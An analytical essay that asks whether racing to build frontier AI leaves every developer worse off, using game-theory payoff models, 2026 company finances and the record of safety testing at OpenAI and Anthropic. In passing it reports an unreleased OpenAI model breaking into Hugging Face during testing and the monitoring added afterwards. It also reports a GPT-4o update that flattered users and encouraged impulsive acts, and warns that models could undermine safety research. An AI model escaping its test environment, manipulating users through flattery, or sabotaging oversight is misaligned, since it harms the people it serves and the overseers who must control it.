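# Whether a competitive AI race leaves every developer worse off

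## The claim that a race harms everyone in it

Many people think that AI companies racing to build and release the strongest models first will each end up worse off than if they had all held back. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out the reasoning in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* while all three worked at OpenAI, one of the competitors. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that no company can realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios described their position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma" in *AI labs face prisoner's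 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A competitive AI race may not leave every developer worse off. Whether it does depends on what each developer gains or loses in each possible outcome, and on what the race is compared with.

### The developers and the race

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, and their order changes within weeks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm, combines results in coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one score. On 27 October it gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. Souissi (2026) reports in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* that another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, ranked first in the first week of November with 60 points,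 one more than Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 46, the highest score for an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run).

These companies compete for customers and for the money, chips, data centres and staff needed for the next model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described even the order in which Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public as part of a battle for computing power. In its prospectus, public since October, Anthropic tells investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier intelligence, as Mills (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found a stronger statement in the prospectus, that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI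 comes to speed up AI research itself.

A race is competition in which a developer's reward depends on reaching a capability or a market before its rivals. It need not have a finish line. Askell and colleagues allowed for a perpetual race, in which companies keep competing to stay ahead.

Deployment means putting a model to use, whether by public release or inside the company that built it. Internal use counts because developers now hand much of their own work to their models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models misbehaving in internal use could undermine its safety research or introduce flaws into the training of later models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Responsible deployment means deploying a model only after testing and safeguards in proportion to the harm it could do. Askell and colleagues used a slightly wider notion, responsible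 development, which requires that most people would find the risk tolerable and that they would accept the evidence used to estimate it. A company that skips its tests fails the second condition even if it causes no harm.

### Two games that look alike

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is the total value of an outcome to a participant. Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to be careful (finish the tests, release later) or fast (skip some tests). Each cell below shows invented payoffs, with A's first and B's second.

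| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. So A does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium is for both companies to be fast, since that is the only pair of choices where neither gains by changing its choice alone.

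Trusting B does not give A a reason to be careful. If A believes B will be careful with probability *p*, A's average payoff is 3*p* from being careful and 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, from being fast. Being fast is better by exactly 1, even if A is certain that B will be careful. A remedy therefore has to change the payoffs. If a regulator or a court takes more than 1 from any company that skips its tests, being careful becomes the better choice whatever B does.

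The game changes if being fast against a careful rival is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the hasty company runs a fair risk of an accident that destroys its own lead. A company that expects its rival to be careful now prefers to be careful (3 against 2), while one that expects its rival to be fast still prefers to be fast (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story of two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one with both companies careful and one with both fast, and both companies prefer the first. Being careful is now the better choice whenever *p*, the chance that the rival is careful, is above one half, so suspicion alone can produce a race that neither company wants. To avoid that race, each company needs good evidence of what the other is doing, but neither needs the threat of a fine.

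*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how dangerous AI far more capable than people must be to turn the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that winning is worth *W*, that the winner loses control of its system with probability *q*, that this harms everyone by *D*, and that nothing happens if nobody builds. Building while the rival holds back is then worthwhile only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*. If the disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once *q* passes 10 per cent; if the two are equal in size, the threshold is 50 per cent. Racing remains the best reply to a rival who races, because the rival's failure would ruin the careful side as well. The essay concludes that an agreement not to build would, strictly speaking, need no enforcement, and that "the hard part is verification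 and assurance". The calculation assumes that the first such system determines the outcome for everybody, which is a large assumption about ordinary commercial models.

The claim is false in Deadlock, a game in which participants do better when all of them race than when all of them hold back. Each round in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has such payoffs, with each player getting 2 points if both are unsafe and 1 if both are safe. Only the risk that builds up over the whole race can make joint safety better. Two safe players can expect 59 points each in total, and two unsafe players 68 each before accounting for the chance of losing everything. Joint safety is better once that chance exceeds 9 in 68, or about 13 per cent. Below that figure, neither player gains from mutual restraint.

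The type of game depends on the actual payoffs, and it may differ from one decision to another. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, presents capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, although the same companies face both choices.

### Three meanings of "worse off"

Strictly, the claim is that each company does worse in a race than under joint restraint, getting 1 instead of 3 in the table. A company can be worse off in this sense and still make a great deal of money.

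A stronger claim is that a company ends up worse off than if it had never competed. The table can't be used to test this because it has no entry for staying out. Askell and colleagues thought that rivals might cut safety until winning was barely worthwhile. In a footnote, they also imagined a winner that considers its own system worse than no system at all, and releases it only because it considers the rival's system even worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a mathematical version with a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which competition drives companies to invest and deploy as fast as they can even though the investment has a negative expected value. However, staying out may not be safe either, because a company that never competed could still be harmed by an accident caused by those that did.

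The last comparison is with what would be best for society, and it can give the opposite result. In a price war every seller loses and customers gain, which is why the law generally forbids sellers from agreeing to end one. Conversely, a race might benefit every developer and harm the public. Economists call such harm an externality, a cost (or a benefit) that falls on people outside the decision. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault, which had put pedestrians and other drivers in danger as well as the owners.

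Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) separates the firms' losses from society's. A disaster ends both firms' profits and affects them in no other way. Fudenberg and Koh add that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the wider damage. Real developers may care to some degree. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Askell and colleagues mostly treated companies as if they sought only profit, an assumption they found implausible but chose as a worst case.

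The claim that a race harms everyone in it depends on whether each company does worse in the race than it would under joint restraint, because only that kind of loss gives the companies a reason of their own to coordinate. If only the public loses, they have no such reason, and governments would have to impose restraint.

### Where the argument comes from

Askell and colleagues begin by observing that companies in most industries suffer consequences for neglecting safety. Buyers who can judge a product's safety pay less for a dangerous one, and accidents damage the maker's reputation. Courts order it to compensate the people it has hurt, and regulators can impose penalties. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that these pressures together have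 raised the minimum level of safety to one most people accept.

They expected all of these pressures to be weaker in AI. Few buyers can inspect an AI system for safety, just as few airline passengers can inspect aviation software. The developer may also misjudge its safety, since nobody fully understands how a large neural network reaches its decisions. Buyers could wait and learn from accidents, but an early accident might do irreversible harm. Much of the harm would also fall on people who bought nothing, such as defendants whom a court assesses with biased software.

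A company's liability is also limited in practice by what it can pay, so it has little financial reason to weigh damage beyond that amount. Insurance would not necessarily raise the limit. In the passage of its prospectus that Nolan quotes, Anthropic concedes that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

In 2019 hardly any regulation was aimed at AI, and companies could move to escape national rules. This part of the account is now out of date, as several US states have since passed laws on frontier AI. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the laws' sponsors called recent reports of AI agents hacking real companies a "warning shot". The federal government has largely resisted binding rules, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

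Competition reduces whatever incentive a company has to spend on safety. A company that is sure of being first will spend on safety until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. With rivals close behind, a dollar spent on speed earns more, so the company spends less on safety. Its rivals' expected places in the race then fall, and they have reason to cut safety spending too. If all of them cut by the same amount, their places are roughly the same as if none had, but each has a riskier system.

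### The premises in order

The argument runs through five steps, each open to a different doubt.

1. Being first pays. Askell and colleagues admitted that it may not. Latecomers can build on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes in the market, and in many industries they have done better than the pioneer. Where a lead is worth little, a developer gives up little by waiting.

2. Speed costs safety. Testing uses time, staff and computing power that could go into the next model. Some safety work also makes a product better or quicker to build, so the premise is only that it adds less to speed than other spending would. Anthropic's prospectus, as Mills quotes it, accepts that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

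3. The harm is shared. One developer's haste creates a danger whose cost falls on the others too, a shared hazard. Companies could lose from a race without this, since each might take on extra risk of its own and gain no ground. But a company that bears the full cost of its own accidents has good reason to avoid them, and its rivals may even profit when it fails. A shared hazard weakens that reason and exposes the careful along with the careless.

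4. Each developer therefore races, although all would prefer joint restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma this follows from the payoffs; in a stag hunt it takes distrust as well. Anthropic, on Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, will admit outside safety assessors on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Such statements are weak evidence about payoffs. A company in either game would say that it will slow down if the others do, and in a prisoner's dilemma it would then break its word. There is also the gap between words and lobbying: Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

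5. Coordination can change the outcome. Askell and colleagues wrote the condition as an inequality. A company will cooperate if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*, where *a* is its payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects alone and *d* when both defect (3, 0, 4 and 1 in the table). Anything that raises the left side or lowers the right side helps, and they derived five conditions for cooperation from it. Cooperation in this sense leaves most of the rivalry in place, since companies that agree on a minimum of safety can still compete on research and products. It does require the right members. When heads of American AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and an agreement among American developers alone would indeed leave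 Moonshot AI free to race.

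## What being first is worth, and what the contest costs

Askell and colleagues limited their argument to races in which arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage and no company yet has an entrenched lead. They listed the usual sources of such an advantage. The first company can patent its methods or keep them secret, buy scarce hardware, data and research talent before its rivals do, and win customers who would later find it costly to switch. The leading AI companies had some of these advantages in late 2026, but none of the companies stayed ahead for long.

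### How long a lead lasts

Google took first place on the Artificial Analysis index from Anthropic in early November. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on 3 December on the Progress Index, the same testing firm's scale for comparing models over time. Taking the two indices together, first place changed hands at least twice between 27 October and 3 December.

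Open-weight models trail proprietary ones by a few months. For each major open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first publicly available proprietary model that had matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December, scored 337 points to Fable 5.2's 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight releases lagged by between 71 days, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and 130 days, for DeepSeek-R1. Since the method counts only public models, the closed laboratories' true lead may be longer.

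How far open-weight models lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the lag at four months on average since January 2026 on its own index of general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten where they are private. Some open-weight models may therefore be weaker in use than their published scores suggest. Still, *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag on the Artificial Analysis index has shrunk from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months more recently.

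On most of these measures, a developer with a new capability can sell it for three to seven months before a substitute appears that anyone can run. The substitute is usually cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60 per cent of the price. For tasks that take a person less than eight hours, Mozilla considers either kind of model good enough. Customers keep paying for the best closed models because those can do longer and more valuable work. By the time open models catch up, the closed ones have improved again, but their developers must keep spending to renew this short lead.

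### What a lead brings

Revenue follows the quality of current models quite closely. OpenAI opened the market with ChatGPT in 2022 and took in more than Anthropic every quarter until Anthropic, a later entrant, overtook it in the second quarter of 2026 (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Anthropic had passed it in business customers in April, according to data from the payments company Ramp (Axios, *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Anthropic's growth then slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to its models being weaker for a time relative to its rivals'. Over the same period, new models and aggressive price cuts helped raise OpenAI's growth from 18 to almost 50 per cent.

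A lead would last longer if customers found it hard to leave. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that leads on benchmarks have a half-life of six to twelve months "but switching costs do not". Its evidence is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which it credits with 54 per cent of the market for coding in large companies. Those companies have built the tool into the systems that test and release their software, and replacing the model would not undo that work. But in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar treats deep integration with customers as something Anthropic still has to achieve. Recent sales support his caution. OpenAI's president said its business sales doubled in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report based partly on the Wall Street Journal. Those buyers are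 clearly not tied to one supplier, though some may use both.

The claim that usage data gives developers an advantage is mostly a forecast. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by continuously training their models on user feedback, which the maker of a downloadable model does not automatically receive. If that were already a large advantage, open-weight models should be falling further behind. Keeping customers' data can also reduce sales, and Mowshowitz includes data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's weak quarter.

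Talent is expensive to keep. OpenAI's share-based pay rose to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界. A leading company can offer shares that seem likely to rise, but its researchers can still leave and take much of what they know with them. A company can still make progress after losing researchers. In 2023, Meta's AI laboratory lost staff to Mistral, a French start-up, in what SemiAnalysis, a research firm, calls the "Mistral exodus". Meta still released Llama 2, the first open model to come near the frontier.

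Investment is probably the most lasting advantage of being first. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars, while OpenAI's last valuation was $852 billion and its existing shares were said to be less in demand (Fortune, 2026). Investors can change their minds, and by late October some were discussing $1.5 to $1.7 trillion for Anthropic instead of the earlier $2 trillion, according to *AI: Anthropic’s S-1* (Parekh, 2026). But Anthropic keeps the money it has already raised, and it has used its position to secure computing power years ahead, including about $161 billion of five-year leases on Google's chips. Even so, Anthropic's success with investors has not prevented OpenAI from raising money, and OpenAI has been able to finance far larger losses than Anthropic's.

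AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic expects to need to beat its rivals, could make a small lead permanent. The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a developer that takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Because progress accelerates, the first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second takes 3. A rival on the same path three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished. Gan chose these numbers for illustration, but they show how the lag of today's best open-weight model could become decisive even if it stayed the same length.

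Public scores show no such acceleration by any one developer so far, but they are poor evidence because a company could use a strong model for its own research and release nothing. If one developer did pull far ahead, the race might become less dangerous in one respect. Askell and colleagues cite research finding that perpetual races tend to end in a monopoly, and that a leader with a large margin has less reason to trade safety for speed. The pressure to make that trade is greatest when rivals are close, as they were in late 2026.

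### How everyone can lose without an accident

The contest is the part of a race that only divides a prize, so that one developer's gain is another's loss. In the standard economic model, the prize has a fixed value *V* and each company's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. A company that spends *x* while its rivals together spend *y* can expect *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. It will go on spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. With *n* equal companies, *y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and solving for *x* gives

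*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

Each company wins *V*/*n* on average, so it keeps *V*/*n*² after its spending.

With three companies and a prize of 90, each spends 20, has a one-in-three chance of winning and nets 10 on average. If all three halve their spending to 10, their chances stay the same and each nets 20 on average. The extra 30 they spend between them in the race gives none of them an advantage.

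They would still find it hard to stop. If all three agree to spend 10 and one goes back to 20, its chance of winning rises to one half and it nets 25, while the other two net 12.5 each. The table shows a company's net result from each choice.

| What the two rivals spend | Company spends 10 | Company spends 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 and 20 | 12.5 | 16 |
| 20 and 20 | 8 | 10 |

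In every row, a company does better by spending 20, although all three would prefer everyone to spend 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it involves no accident, no harm to the public and no mistake by any company.

The waste grows with the number of competitors. Two companies would spend half of the prize between them, three would spend two thirds, and ten would spend nine tenths. Even with ten, each can expect to come out slightly ahead, so the model supports the claim that racers do worse than they would under joint restraint, but not the stronger claim that they would have done better to stay out. Staying out would be better only if they miscalculated. If the three companies spend 20 each because they believe the prize is 90, and it turns out to be 50, each can expect less than 17 back.

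The advantages developers gain by cutting safety work can cancel out in the same way. In Gan's model, which combines a contest with a risk of catastrophe, the contest accounts for roughly half of the extra danger from racing.

### What the developers earn, lose and owe

Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Most of the loss came from convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares, which Anthropic had issued to raise money, and had nothing to do with competing. When the company's value rises, so does the value of the notes, and the company must record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves it. These charges made up $94 billion of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of the year (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic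 posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*).

Anthropic's operating loss, which excludes the notes, was $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity, without which Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Computing costs are more relevant to the race. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs it significantly more than capacity under multi-year deals. Anthropic pays some of that premium because it is hurrying, though some may reflect customers arriving faster than it had planned.

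OpenAI's position was much worse. The adjusted figures below leave out pay in shares for both companies and, for Anthropic, the charitable charges.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | profit of about $2.5 billion | loss of $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

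OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion, including $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Unlike the revaluation of Anthropic's notes, that pay is a cost of competing, because OpenAI would otherwise have to attract its staff with cash. Dina points out that the companies' revenue figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

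Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion is due within twelve months, roughly a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments not included in the $895.4 billion. OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, so there is no equivalent figure from a filing.

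Anthropic's spending commitments are not losses, because it will receive data centres and chips that it can use to serve customers as well as to train models. But they do reduce what it could save by holding back. In the contest model each company saves 10 this way, which is only possible if the 10 is still unspent. A company that has already promised the money saves much less, and it needs high sales to meet its bills. The longer developers compete on these terms, the less they stand to gain from an agreement to slow down.

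The accounts do not separate spending on the race from other spending. The closest measure is research spending. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that research took most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, while serving customers took less than a third. The bill is also growing fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, and puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year.

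### If spending enlarges the market

All of this treats the prize as fixed, but the AI market is growing. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $18 billion in the second quarter and $27 billion in the third. Both grew by roughly half, so neither can have grown mainly at the other's expense. Research has also brought in more revenue relative to what it costs. On Parekh's figures, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue at the start of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. If better models create work that nobody could buy before, developers that spend money to build them sooner are expanding the market as well as competing for shares of it.

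The contest model can allow for a prize that grows with spending. Suppose the prize is 45 plus 50 cents for every dollar that the three companies spend. Each again spends 20, which makes the prize 75 and leaves each with 5. If they all halve their spending, the prize shrinks to 60, but each now nets 10. They still gain from restraint because each dollar they save shrinks the prize by only 50 cents. If each dollar of spending added more than a dollar to the prize, the companies would all be poorer for holding back, and the race would harm them only if it brought some other danger.

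Rapid growth does not show which case applies. Revenue in 2026 depends on everything the companies have ever spent, but the claim is about what the last few billion dollars added. A slower pace might also delay income rather than eliminate it. At Gan's assumed discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, a prize that arrives a year late loses only about 3 per cent of its value. Investors in young companies usually demand far higher returns, so waiting probably costs more than this, and it would cost more still if a company outside the agreement took the customers in the meantime.

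The similarity of the leading models is better evidence. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were one point apart on the Artificial Analysis index in October. Each company had paid for its own research to reach almost the same level. A market with only one of the two models would have offered customers nearly the same capability, but probably at a higher price. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters, and customers kept that money.

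## How competition affects testing and release

A leading developer may be only weeks ahead of its closest rival, so it can lose its lead by running a safety test that takes a month. Askell and colleagues pointed out that a safeguard can also make a product worse, as a speed limit does for a self-driving car. A company may also have to give up a profitable product, such as a face-recognition system that could undermine civil liberties.

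A developer in a hurry can shorten its tests, or move staff and computing power from safety work to the next model. It can also relax the thresholds at which its own rules require stronger safeguards, or release a model before the safeguards are ready.

In August 2026, OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring compulsory after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The requirement applies whenever OpenAI trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Automatic classifiers check the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent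 to the computing power needed. On the same number of chips, a ten-week training run would take twelve weeks.

This is good evidence that safety precautions can slow a developer down, but not that competition had made OpenAI skimp on them. The company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do, a mistake that a company with no rivals could also make.

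### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine its new model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved described less thorough tests and too few resources. OpenAI had promised to test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Such tests can require fine-tuning, or training a model further on specialised data, to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models for these tests. OpenAI had also run some tests on checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model, and then kept developing the model afterwards. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

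Cutting months from testing could leave dangerous capabilities undiscovered. A person familiar with the GPT-4 tests said they revealed such capabilities only after two months, according to the technology site Windows Central. The same article cites an earlier report that OpenAI sent invitations to the 2024 launch party for GPT-4o before its safety team had tested the model.

None of these accounts links the shorter tests to any particular harm, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a dangerous ability can go unnoticed for a long time if nobody tests for it.

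The evidence that competition led OpenAI to cut its safety testing comes mainly from unnamed insiders, who told the Financial Times that the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Although testers know how long they were given, they may not know the reason.

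OpenAI gave another explanation in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs. It wrote that advances in reasoning now let it improve models with less training, so it could release them more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models.

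Automation could explain why a test takes days instead of months, but not why OpenAI left out the fine-tuning. And a company that can release models more often still has to choose to do so. OpenAI says it has since given outside testers versions of its models with fewer safeguards, which makes the underlying abilities easier to see. But it also gave them early checkpoints, so the former employee's objection would still apply. The reports are good evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests and fair evidence that rivalry was one reason.

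### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this sycophancy. Users complained at once, and three days later OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's release process had never included a test for sycophancy, so the company had not cut one to save time. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests had generally looked good. Users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with other users', also liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company sided with the users, which it later called "the wrong call".

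*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that people in an A/B test were more likely to return to the new version every day, and that the rate of return had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. It also reports that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

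After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI restored the March version, which was also too flattering. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine people who went to hospital and three who died. The April update was in use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases, and the decision to keep the March version may have done more harm.

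OpenAI did not mention rivals in its account of the episode, and a company without rivals would also want its customers to return. Better evidence of competitive pressure comes from October 2025, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a safer model that some users found cold. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. After concluding that it had dealt with the serious mental health problems, OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot.

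In this case, OpenAI was competing for people's approval, and speed mattered little. Some people liked the safer product less, and more time for testing would not remove that conflict between safety and popularity.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches either threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

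In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and publish information to prove that they are stronger.

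The argument for the clause is that safeguards on one model prevent less harm when an equally capable model is available without them. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI and a second company with the same clause both score 8. If a third company then releases an equally dangerous model with a score of 3, the clause lets both companies drop to just above 3, provided they judge that the overall risk would hardly change. The clause could not have started this decline, because it doesn't let either company move first. But it could allow the least careful developer to lower the standards of the others. The clause might also discourage that developer from cutting its safeguards, because doing so would give it less of an advantage if the others could follow.

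Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, assesses whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The four conditions in the competitor clause do not apply to this assessment.

The same revision removed persuasion from the risks OpenAI tests for under the framework. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that other policies covered it. It gave no reason related to competition.

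In 2026 OpenAI tightened its safeguards instead. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards. It had already paused work on the model and begun rewriting the framework, most of which it thought no longer suited the systems it was building. The competitor clause therefore shows that OpenAI wanted to be free to respond to a careless rival, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has ever done so.

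### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The company promised to adopt stricter safeguards each time its models reached a new level of capability, and to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready. It dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compared the two versions of the policy for GovAI, a research organisation. Anthropic kept its existing protections, including those against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. But it turned some future commitments, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also removed a threshold that would have required it to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once its AI could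 do the job of an entry-level researcher. The next threshold is now much higher. Anthropic's models reach it when they could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or when AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research.

Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

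However, Anthropic states in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for. The company changed its rules because it expected to be forced to choose between a pause and its place in the race.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It explained that its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, so Anthropic can no longer argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials finish only after more powerful models have come out. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Security would be an obstacle even if Anthropic had no competitors. It cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that the highest level of security is "currently not possible"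 and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. If passing a threshold means expensive safeguards or a pause, a company has a reason not to admit that a model has passed it. A developer under pressure might run every test in full and still interpret the results too favourably.

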